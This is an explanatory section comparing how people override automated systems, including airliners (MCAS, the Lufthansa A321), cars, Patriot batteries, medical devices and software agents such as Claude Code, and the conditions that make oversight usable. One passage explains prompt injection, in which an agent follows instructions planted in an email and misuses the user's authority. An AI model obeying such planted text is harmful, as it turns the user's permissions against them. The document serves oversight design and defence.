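Airliners, cars, air-defence weapons, medical devices and software agents all give people some way to override a machine. This section compares them by asking who can override, what they have to do, how much time they have, what they still control afterwards, and who can take the override away from them. It covers airliners at the greatest length because their flight recorders show in detail what happened when pilots tried to override the automation.

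### Airbus limits and Boeing limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to the machinery that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Because every command passes through these computers, engineers can program them to keep the aircraft within its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely.

Airbus has built such limits into its airliners since the A320 of 1988 (Airbus, 2023). In normal operation they cap how steeply the aircraft can bank, climb or descend, how fast it can fly, and how much load a manoeuvre can put on the structure. They also cap the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing at too large an angle stalls and loses lift. Under this hard protection, a pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets as much as the limits allow and no more.

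The Boeing 777 has soft protection. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) classes it as "envelope protection", which deters a pilot from crossing a limit, rather than "envelope limiting", which prevents it. If the pilot rolls the aircraft past a preset bank angle, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can roll further by applying more force. The pilot must make a similar effort on the control column to fly too slowly or too fast.

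Some pilots wanted Airbus to do the same. Airliner limits typically stop a pilot from pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), which may not be enough to clear a mountain. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the US pilots' union, who accepted that a harder pull might damage the aircraft but said that "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Pilots who agreed with him also cited a China Airlines 747 whose crew recovered from a high-speed upset in 1985 by pulling well over 2.5 g.

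Supporters of hard limits reply that such limits make an emergency simpler. An Airbus pilot who sees terrain ahead can pull fully back at once, while a 777 pilot has to judge how far past the limit is too far. Limits might also have prevented the 747's upset. Airbus credits the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection, with an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents. But it includes the Boeing 777 and 787 among them, so the figure doesn't help much in choosing between hard and soft limits.

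Both designs can also lose their limits entirely. On the 777, a switch on the overhead panel disconnects the main flight computers, and the pilot's controls then command the actuators directly. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that Airbus's protections survive any single failure but can disappear after certain combinations of failures, and that pilots must be able to fly without them. An Airbus crew can therefore remove a hard limit by switching off equipment that the limit depends on.

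### Forty-eight minutes to find a switch

A Lufthansa crew had to override their aircraft's computers on 5 November 2014. Their A321 was nearing 31,000 feet on its way from Bilbao to Munich when two of its three angle-of-attack probes froze. The maximum angle of attack the computers allow falls as the aircraft speeds up, and it dropped below the frozen readings. The computers then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

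According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the first officer pulled back on the sidestick and got no response. About 45 seconds after switching off the autopilot, he told the captain, who took over and pulled fully back. The aircraft levelled off 4,000 feet lower, but only while somebody held the stick more than halfway back. The computers had compared the readings from three probes and rejected the one from the third probe, which was working, because it differed from the other two.

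The crew found no checklist for the problem. They contacted the airline's maintenance department at 08:11, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, and first tried switching off the unit that processed data from the healthy probe, but this made no difference. A technician then worked out that the other two probes might have frozen. At 08:59, according to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the crew switched off one of the units with a bad probe. That left the flight computers without enough data for the stall limit, so they stopped applying it. The aircraft flew level by itself again and landed normally in Munich.

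The crew were allowed to switch off that unit and had a switch for it, but for 48 minutes they did not know that doing so would help. Airbus sent operators a procedure in December, and *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), issued by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gave US airlines two days to put it in the flight manual. Under the procedure, the crew must immediately turn off two of the three air data units if the nose keeps dropping and the sidestick cannot stop it. A companion directive, FAA (2015), covers the larger A330 and A340. The FAA estimated that the change would take one hour's work per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) later ordered the replacement of certain probes.

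A manual can't fix every fault of this kind. In November 2025, US and European regulators ordered airlines to replace certain flight-control computers after an A320 pitched down without a command from its crew. The US order covered about 545 US-registered aircraft, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025).

### The 737 MAX

Two surfaces on the tail of a Boeing 737 raise and lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevator with the control column. The larger horizontal stabiliser sets the *trim*, which determines how hard the pilot has to push or pull to hold the aircraft steady. If the stabiliser is far out of position, the elevator may not be able to compensate.

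The 737 MAX has bigger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Each command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds.

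When Boeing first delivered the aircraft, MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS activated when it wasn't needed. The crew had several ways to respond, but each had a weakness.

| What the pilots could do | What it did | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the control column | Raised the nose with the elevator | Repeated MCAS commands could overpower the elevator |
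| Press the trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped and reversed the stabiliser | MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch |
| Set the two cutout switches to CUTOUT | Disconnected the stabiliser's motor, which ended MCAS commands | The pilots lost electric trim too and had to turn a wheel by hand |
| Extend the flaps | Took the aircraft out of the conditions in which MCAS worked | Pilots had no reason to know this |

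The last row follows from what Boeing had told pilots. The Indonesian accident report, as The Independent quotes it, found that neither the aircraft manuals nor pilot training covered MCAS, which made it hard for crews to diagnose the problem. Crews did have a general checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which included the cutout switches.

A Lion Air crew used those switches successfully on 28 October 2018. The US accident investigator NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the captain set them to CUTOUT, moved them back, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew with no prior warning could deal with the failure. But The Independent reports that a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped solve the problem, so the case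 is weak evidence about a normal crew of two. The captain did not mention the cutout switches in his report to maintenance, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

The next crew did not use the cutout switches. They countered MCAS with the trim switches, and they had the flaps extended for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots responded to every command but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

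Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure that included the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used those switches in March 2019, after two MCAS commands. This cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, which was already out of position. The wheel would not turn by hand at that speed, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, a sign that they had restored power to the motor. Restoring power also reconnected MCAS, which acted again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

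Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond much faster, dealing with a malfunction correctly within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser. The test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a bad sensor, such as the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that the accident crews faced at the same time.

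The redesign mostly restricted MCAS:

- It compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pressing the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It must stop while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

Boeing also revised or added eight procedures, and the FAA required new training. The FAA said it wanted safe flight to no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. That is a better standard than requiring only that an override exist. The original MCAS would have met the weaker standard because pilots could stop it at any time, but it could start again five seconds later unless they also cut out the motor.

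### A car with a driver and a taxi without one

A driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed disengages when the driver brakes or turns the wheel, but how much of it disengages depends on the car. In some models, braking turns off all the assistance, while turning the wheel turns off only the automatic steering and leaves cruise control running. A driver who swerves around an obstacle may then find the car still accelerating toward its set speed.

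As with emergency braking, the carmaker decides which actions count as an override. It has much less control over the brake pedal, which in most cars still works if the assistance software fails.

When a taxi has no driver, some of the driver's powers pass to nobody. A passenger can usually ask the car to pull over, through a button or an app, but cannot steer or brake. The car selects where to stop, and on a fast road stopping may take a while. The request is a stop rather than a takeover because it ends the trip without giving the passenger control of the driving.

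For remote staff, SAE's standard on driving automation distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a person operates the vehicle from elsewhere, from *remote assistance*, in which a person gives information or advice to a vehicle that cannot continue on its own. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, relies on remote assistance. When a car meets an unexpected road closure, for example, it can send an employee images and a query about whether a lane is open. The employee answers or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether the path is safe to drive.

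This works because the car can wait for an answer. Remote help could not prevent a collision one second away, because the employee would have to notice the danger over a mobile network, in a car that had not sent a request for help. A driver in an ordinary car might be able to brake in that second, but nobody in the taxi can, so safety then depends on the software alone.

Remote assistance can also leave cars waiting in the road if one employee serves many cars and they all need help at once, such as when a power cut darkens a city's traffic lights.

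The operating company has the widest powers. It can stop sending cars into an area, recall the whole fleet to its depots or change the software in every vehicle. It also decides what the passenger's button does and which questions reach the remote staff. These powers take effect more slowly than a brake pedal, but they can affect every car at once.

### Patriot: from approval to veto

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them from evidence such as speed, flight path and response to an electronic identification signal. The crew can then run engagements in two ways.

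In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and the operator must order the launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator vetoes the launch. Automatic mode exists mainly for ballistic missiles, which may leave a crew too little time to consider each one.

Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic changes who controls the trigger, but in both modes the computer does most of the work of identifying objects. An operator who approves a launch may therefore be relying on the same mistaken classification that would have caused an automatic launch. Approval protects against this only if the operator has other information, such as a radio report that friendly aircraft are in the area.

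US air-defence orders also distinguish two ways of stopping. After "cease fire", the crew stops firing at a target but keeps tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, to keep missiles in flight from intercepting. An operator who realises that the target is a friendly aircraft needs "hold fire", which works only until the missile arrives.

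At any given time, a higher headquarters decides whether the crew may fire only in self-defence, only at targets identified as hostile, or at anything not identified as friendly. It can therefore forbid an engagement that the battery's own operator would have approved. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, a weapon should also end an engagement or request further human input if it cannot complete the engagement as its operator intended.

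### A prescribing alert and an insulin pump

When a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, many hospital prescribing systems interrupt with an alert. The doctor can override it by dismissing the alert, perhaps after giving a reason, and the order goes ahead. This is a form of soft protection in which the person overrides the machine with a click rather than with extra force on a steering wheel.

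The doctor can usually take as long as the patient's condition allows. If the doctor dismisses the alert by mistake, a pharmacist may still query the order or a nurse may refuse to give the drug. The hospital can switch off an alert that doctors find useless, or turn one into a *hard stop* that they cannot dismiss without somebody else's agreement. A hard stop prevents more bad orders, but it can delay a drug that the patient needs, as when the doctor knows about the interaction and has judged the alternative to be worse. The same trade-off arises when a car blocks a lane change.

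The wearer of an automated insulin pump can override its software. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin continuously, but too much can cause unconsciousness or death. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the software adjusts the dose without the wearer's approval. The wearer normally still has to enter meals. If the pump is giving too much insulin, the wearer can suspend delivery, often within seconds.

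Suspending the pump does not remove insulin it has already delivered. That insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, and the wearer may have to eat sugar to counteract it. Leaving the pump suspended is also unsafe, because pump users generally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies and can become seriously ill within hours if nothing replaces the pump's supply.

For this reason, a second override matters as much as the first. The wearer can usually turn off the automatic adjustment and manage the pump's preset insulin rate themselves. This suits a wearer who distrusts the software but still needs insulin, while a wearer whose glucose is falling fast would want to suspend delivery.

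The people who can limit these overrides are often nearby. On some pumps, a parent can lock the controls so that a small child cannot accidentally change the dose. The lock also prevents the child from suspending the pump, so an adult has to be within reach.

### Software agents

A software agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that edit files, send email or make payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), treats each call as the point where somebody's permission must apply. The review cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on something instead of only reading it.

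In late 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could read a project's files freely but by default asked before it edited one or ran most commands. The user could approve a single action or set rules in advance that allowed a type of action, forbade it or required approval each time. Rules that forbade an action took priority over rules that allowed it. The user could also let the agent act without asking at all. With these settings, the user could change the level of automation on the ten-level scale without changing the model.

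The user could press the escape key to interrupt the agent, then redirect it or carry on alone. The user could also rewind, which restored files to an earlier state, but this covered only edits made with the agent's own editing tool. If the agent had deleted a file by running a command or had sent data to another service, the user had to repair the damage some other way.

The user is only one of the parties with authority. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. A user may ask for something the organisation prohibits, and the organisation may connect tools that a given user has no right to use. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrator could set rules that users could not change, including one that removed the option to skip all questions. The developer decides which modes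 and settings exist and can change them in an update.

| Party | Before an action | During the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approves it, or sets rules within the administrator's limits | Interrupts the agent | Restores some of the changed files |
| Administrator | Sets rules that the user cannot loosen | Can withdraw the agent's access to the organisation's systems | Can check whatever logs the organisation keeps |
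| Developer | Decides which permissions and modes the product offers | Can cut off access to a model that runs on its servers | Can change the product for everyone |

Per-action approval may not reveal why an agent proposed an action, and none of these settings fixes that. An agent that reads email may find a message containing an attacker's instructions and follow them, which is known as *prompt injection*. The agent then uses the user's authority to do what the attacker wants. An approval request might show that the agent is about to forward a document, but not that a stranger's message led it to do so. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check to cover where a proposed action came from as well as what it is.

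They also identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of separate actions as one of the two main unsolved problems. Someone who approves 50 small file transfers may have approved the removal of a whole database without ever being asked about it. They judge that few documented deployments can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it later.

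### The deployments compared

| Deployment | Who can override, and how | Time available | What remains under control | Who can limit the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner: Airbus A321 | The crew, by turning off air data units | Seconds to minutes, depending on height | The aircraft, with fewer protections | Airbus and regulators |
| Airliner: original 737 MAX | The crew, with trim or cutout switches | Five seconds between MCAS commands | After cutout, trim by hand if the wheel will turn | Boeing and regulators |
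| Car with driver assistance | The driver, by braking or steering | Often a second or two | The whole car, though cruise control may stay on | The carmaker |
| Driverless taxi | The passenger, by asking it to stop; the company, by halting the fleet | Too slow for an imminent crash | The car stops, but nobody inside can drive it | The operating company |
| Patriot in automatic mode | The operator, by vetoing a launch or ordering "hold fire" | Seconds to minutes | Perhaps a missile in flight | Higher command |
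| Prescribing alert | The doctor, by dismissing it | As long as the patient can wait | The order, which others can still query | The hospital |
| Insulin pump | The wearer, by suspending it or setting a fixed rate | Minutes, but insulin acts for hours | Future doses only | The manufacturer, or a parent with a lock |
| Software agent | The user, by refusing, interrupting or rewinding | Unlimited before an approval, perhaps seconds afterwards | Some files, but not messages already sent | The administrator and the developer |

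These cases are too few and too varied to show how common any arrangement is, but they show that stopping a machine often leaves its earlier actions in place. The stabiliser stays where MCAS put it, the insulin stays in the body and the email stays in the recipient's inbox. Even a stop that works can therefore come too late, and the person may also need a way to correct what the machine has done, such as a trim wheel they can turn by hand or sugar to counter the insulin.

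Several of the overrides remove something useful along with the fault. The Ethiopian crew could disconnect MCAS only by giving up the electric trim they needed to recover. The Lufthansa crew lost a real stall limit to escape a false one. People may reasonably hesitate over such a choice, especially if they do not know what else the switch turns off. Designers can make the choice easier by providing a way to take over as well as a way to stop, as insulin pumps do.

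Designers have responded to short reaction times in opposite ways. Patriot's automatic mode gives the machine more authority because a person might approve a launch too late, while Boeing's redesign gave MCAS less because a pilot might correct it too late. The difference makes sense if waiting is the greater danger with Patriot and a wrong action is the greater danger with MCAS. But a Patriot battery can face both dangers on the same day, if it encounters a ballistic missile and a friendly aircraft that looks like one.

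## Can the person who holds an override use it?

The Lufthansa crew had the right and the means to remove a false stall limit, but for 48 minutes they lacked the knowledge to do it. That knowledge requires both noticing a problem and understanding it. Even a person who does both may not use the override if doing so could leave them worse off.

### Five conditions

| Condition | What it requires | A case in which it failed |
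|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The person perceives that something is wrong | Drivers in a simulator whose automatic steering failed silently before a curve |
| Understanding | The person knows what the machine is doing and what would correct it | The Lufthansa crew |
| Time | The person can act before the harm occurs | French drivers whose cars braked hard on an empty motorway |
| A working control | The control has the effect it should | The Ethiopian 737 MAX, whose trim wheel would not turn by hand |
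| Freedom from penalty | The person can use the override without suffering for it | Staff at NaviHealth, an American company that manages care after hospital |

The last case comes from a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who strayed further risked losing their jobs. The company replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage. That may be true on paper, but employees have only a weak override if they can be disciplined for using it.

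An override works only if the person meets all five conditions, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each one, given that the earlier ones were met. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor has a 95% chance of meeting each of four conditions but only a 30% chance of noticing the fault. The override then works about 24% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.30). Perfecting the other four would raise that only to 30%, while doubling the chance of noticing would raise it to 49%. A bigger stop button therefore does little for a supervisor who hasn't noticed the fault. The conditions also affect one another, since a person who notices the fault late has less time to understand it.

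Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give a similar list of conditions for human control, including attention, training, an adequate interface and incentives that favour stepping in. Most of these are outside the operator's control. The American advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI, that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. ARI wants the military to certify designs before it awards a contract.

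### How quickly drivers take over

The most thorough measurements of how long people need to use an override come from cars. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent. In experiments with longer average times, takeover times also varied more between drivers.

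In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton timed how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control after a non-urgent request. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading a newspaper. The range matters more than the average because a car has to hand over to whoever is sitting in it. UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds before the car begins its minimum risk manoeuvre, which would have been enough for most of these drivers but not for the slowest. They might have responded faster in an emergency.

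Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, such as gripping the wheel or switching the automation off, but drivers need longer to drive well again. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over.

### Automation bias and lost practice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. It may cause a person to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation because they fail to understand the evidence against it, even when that evidence is in plain view.

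Training does not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design contributes to the bias even among pilots. Chatbots may make it worse. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

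A person who does notice the fault may be out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, which usually means dealing with the unexpected. The operator stops practising the task and loses skill, but still has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

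Recent evidence from medicine fits her argument. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

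Some skills last better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments without the automation's help. These difficulties make overriding harder, because it depends on diagnosing the problem at least as much as on handling the controls.

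### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for these missiles, which covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

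The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. By the ministry's account they launched the missile themselves, so they could have saved the Tornado by waiting. Its flight path was changing, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they had little reason to doubt the screen:

- The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. Its transponder had a fault that its own crew did not know about.
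- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had given little attention to recognising false alarms.

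*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew fired "in perceived self-defense" and within their rules. The crew had the right and the means to hold fire, and a minute in which to do it, but they lacked the information to know that they should.

The second case shows how a safeguard can fail. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado incident, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to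 prepare them. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

The standby rule had in effect turned a veto into an approval, since nothing would fire until a person acted. But the order that gave approval was also the ordinary order to get ready, and the officer either did not know or did not remember what it would do in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

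The US Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would have suited heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Emergency brakes also encounter far more harmless cases than dangerous ones. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

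Hawley doubts that involvement alone would help. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice, and he thinks reliable supervision of a complex system may be too much to ask of anyone. A general described the problem to his laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still does not want to abolish the automatic mode, and the war record supports him. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

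### A false report about a Chinese ship

Unlike the Patriot computer, which could launch a missile, the AI system in a spring 2026 case had no control over any weapon, yet it came close to causing a military confrontation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military during the war with Iran. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

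The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Both accounts rely on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Central Command, which was responsible for forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

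Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public account does not show what the analyst checked, and a careless analyst can also misread a manifest without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always existed. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

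The boarding was stopped in this case, though military planes were already in the air. Nobody has explained publicly how officials found the error, so it is hard to know whether a routine check caught it or they were lucky. The commanders clearly had the power to call off the boarding, but they needed a reason to use it, and the report in front of them was a reason to go ahead.

### Does it matter who makes the decision?

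An experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared three designs for dividing decisions between a person and an AI agent. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to play a doctor in a simulated pandemic. None worked in or studied medicine. In each round they had to assign each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Everyone first did a round alone and then tried the three designs in random order.

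| Design | Who decided | Decisions that followed the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | The person | Fewest |
| Advice | The person, after seeing the agent's data and recommendation | More than alone |
| Division | The person chose which patients to give the agent, and each decided on their own share | Most |
| Prior instruction | The agent, for every patient, using the guidelines and the person's stated values | No clear difference from working alone |

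The researchers measured control in three ways. For *normative control*, a medical expert judged which decisions complied with ethical guidelines on triage. About 54% did overall, partly because there were too few beds to follow the guidelines for everyone. For *subjective control*, participants rated how much control they had felt and how content they were with a sample of the decisions. For *moral control*, the researchers compared decisions with each participant's own views on whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count. They found no relationship between the two in any design, which they attribute to their method of eliciting the values.

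The advice and division designs also had the most simulated survivors. Under prior instruction, people could not influence the agent's decisions once it had started. They found that design less likeable and felt less moral burden. Their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between designs, although the paper's abstract suggests that they exercised more control when advising or dividing the work. The study had only about 20 participants, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, people did not clearly report feeling less in control when they could no longer intervene, so an organisation should not rely on operators' impressions to find out whether they have a usable override.

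Participants always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of their later improvement, but it cannot explain the differences among the three designs. The participants were also laypeople playing a game, and Van den Bosch and colleagues warn against drawing final conclusions for real hospitals.

### Approving too much and overriding too much

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, a software agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so users weren't necessarily careless. But a person who has approved 13 requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

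According to figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, experienced users let the agent act without asking in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It is unknown whether they interrupted at the right moments.

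People sometimes override correct advice, so a higher override rate isn't necessarily a sign of better control. Suppose an algorithm is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who overrides 40 of the algorithm's answers, 30 of which were wrong, raises the number of correct decisions to 970. If a second reviewer instead overrides 200 answers, of which only 20 were wrong, the number falls to 790, well below the 950 that would have been correct with no overrides.

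*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seem to have made better use of information it lacked. Removing the override would therefore prevent many bad decisions, but also some very good ones.

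A 2025 field study supports the same conclusion. Robert Korom and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. An AI tool checked clinicians' notes and showed red alerts for serious concerns, but clinicians were free to ignore the alerts. With the tool, about 20% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, compared with about 40% in a group whose clinicians could not see the alerts. Clinicians with the tool, who went along with it more often, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed a sample of visits. Patients' reports of their recovery did not clearly differ between the groups.

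Breaking a rule can also be good judgement. Some participants in the TNO experiment put a very ill but otherwise fit patient on the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive care bed for someone worse off. As a result, they followed the guidelines better overall, though they would have scored worse on a count of individual departures.

### What helps

In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before they see a machine's answer. Some participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than participants who simply got the advice with an explanation. But they liked the most effective versions least, so a company that surveys its users might well drop those versions.

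Another approach is to ask people for permission less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer where it could work freely, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Fewer requests leave people more attention for each one, though the figure doesn't measure the quality of their decisions. A third option is the TNO division design, in which people kept the cases they chose and delegated the rest.

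The Army changed Patriot training after 2003. Crews now practise incidents like those in Iraq and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomes the changes but reports no measured improvement. By 2017, training was still not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming expert, and similar mistakes kept occurring in tests when events did not follow the script.

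### When nobody can step in

No remedy will let a person supervise a machine that acts within milliseconds. To work out what remains possible in such cases, Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control* from *oversight*, terms that laws and standards often use interchangeably. Control, such as a veto, takeover or stop, is operational. It happens before or during the machine's action and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight reviews what has happened, as in an audit of last month's decisions, or works through policy and management. It aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them.

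Oversight and control overlap when a person watches a machine and can intervene. Manheim and Homewood call the watching "active oversight", but it prevents harm only if the person also has a means of control. Similarly, a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before release, prevents harm only if somebody fixes the problems they find.

| Approach | Example | When it is infeasible |
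|---|---|---|
| Control by limits set in advance | A maximum dose on an infusion pump | Designers cannot specify the conditions or the range of actions |
| Human control or active oversight in real time | A person who can reject or halt an action | The machine acts too fast, or the person cannot tell a bad action from a good one |
| Oversight afterwards | A bank that reverses a fraudulent payment | Nobody detects the failure, or the harm is irreversible |

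A car's fuel injection is too fast for a person to control, but engineers understand it well enough to set limits in advance. By contrast, a programmer may have all day to read a language model's change to a large system and still be unable to foresee its effects, so watching the model work adds little. Automated tests can catch some errors, and the programmer can undo the change later if somebody notices the damage. A missile launch cannot be undone, although an inquiry may prevent the next mistake.

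An arrangement that works can also stop working when people use the machine differently. A self-driving car might rely on an adult passenger to take over in heavy rain. If the owner sends it to collect the children from school, it has no adult on board to take over, even though its design still assumes one.

Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers and the organisations that use their systems to document a case for how each risk is supervised, stating who supervises, what makes that feasible and how it could fail. Saying that a human is in the loop would not be enough. If a system is too fast to interrupt, too open-ended to limit in advance and capable of irreversible harm, they may be unable to make that case. The remaining decision is whether to deploy the system, which is rarely up to the operator.

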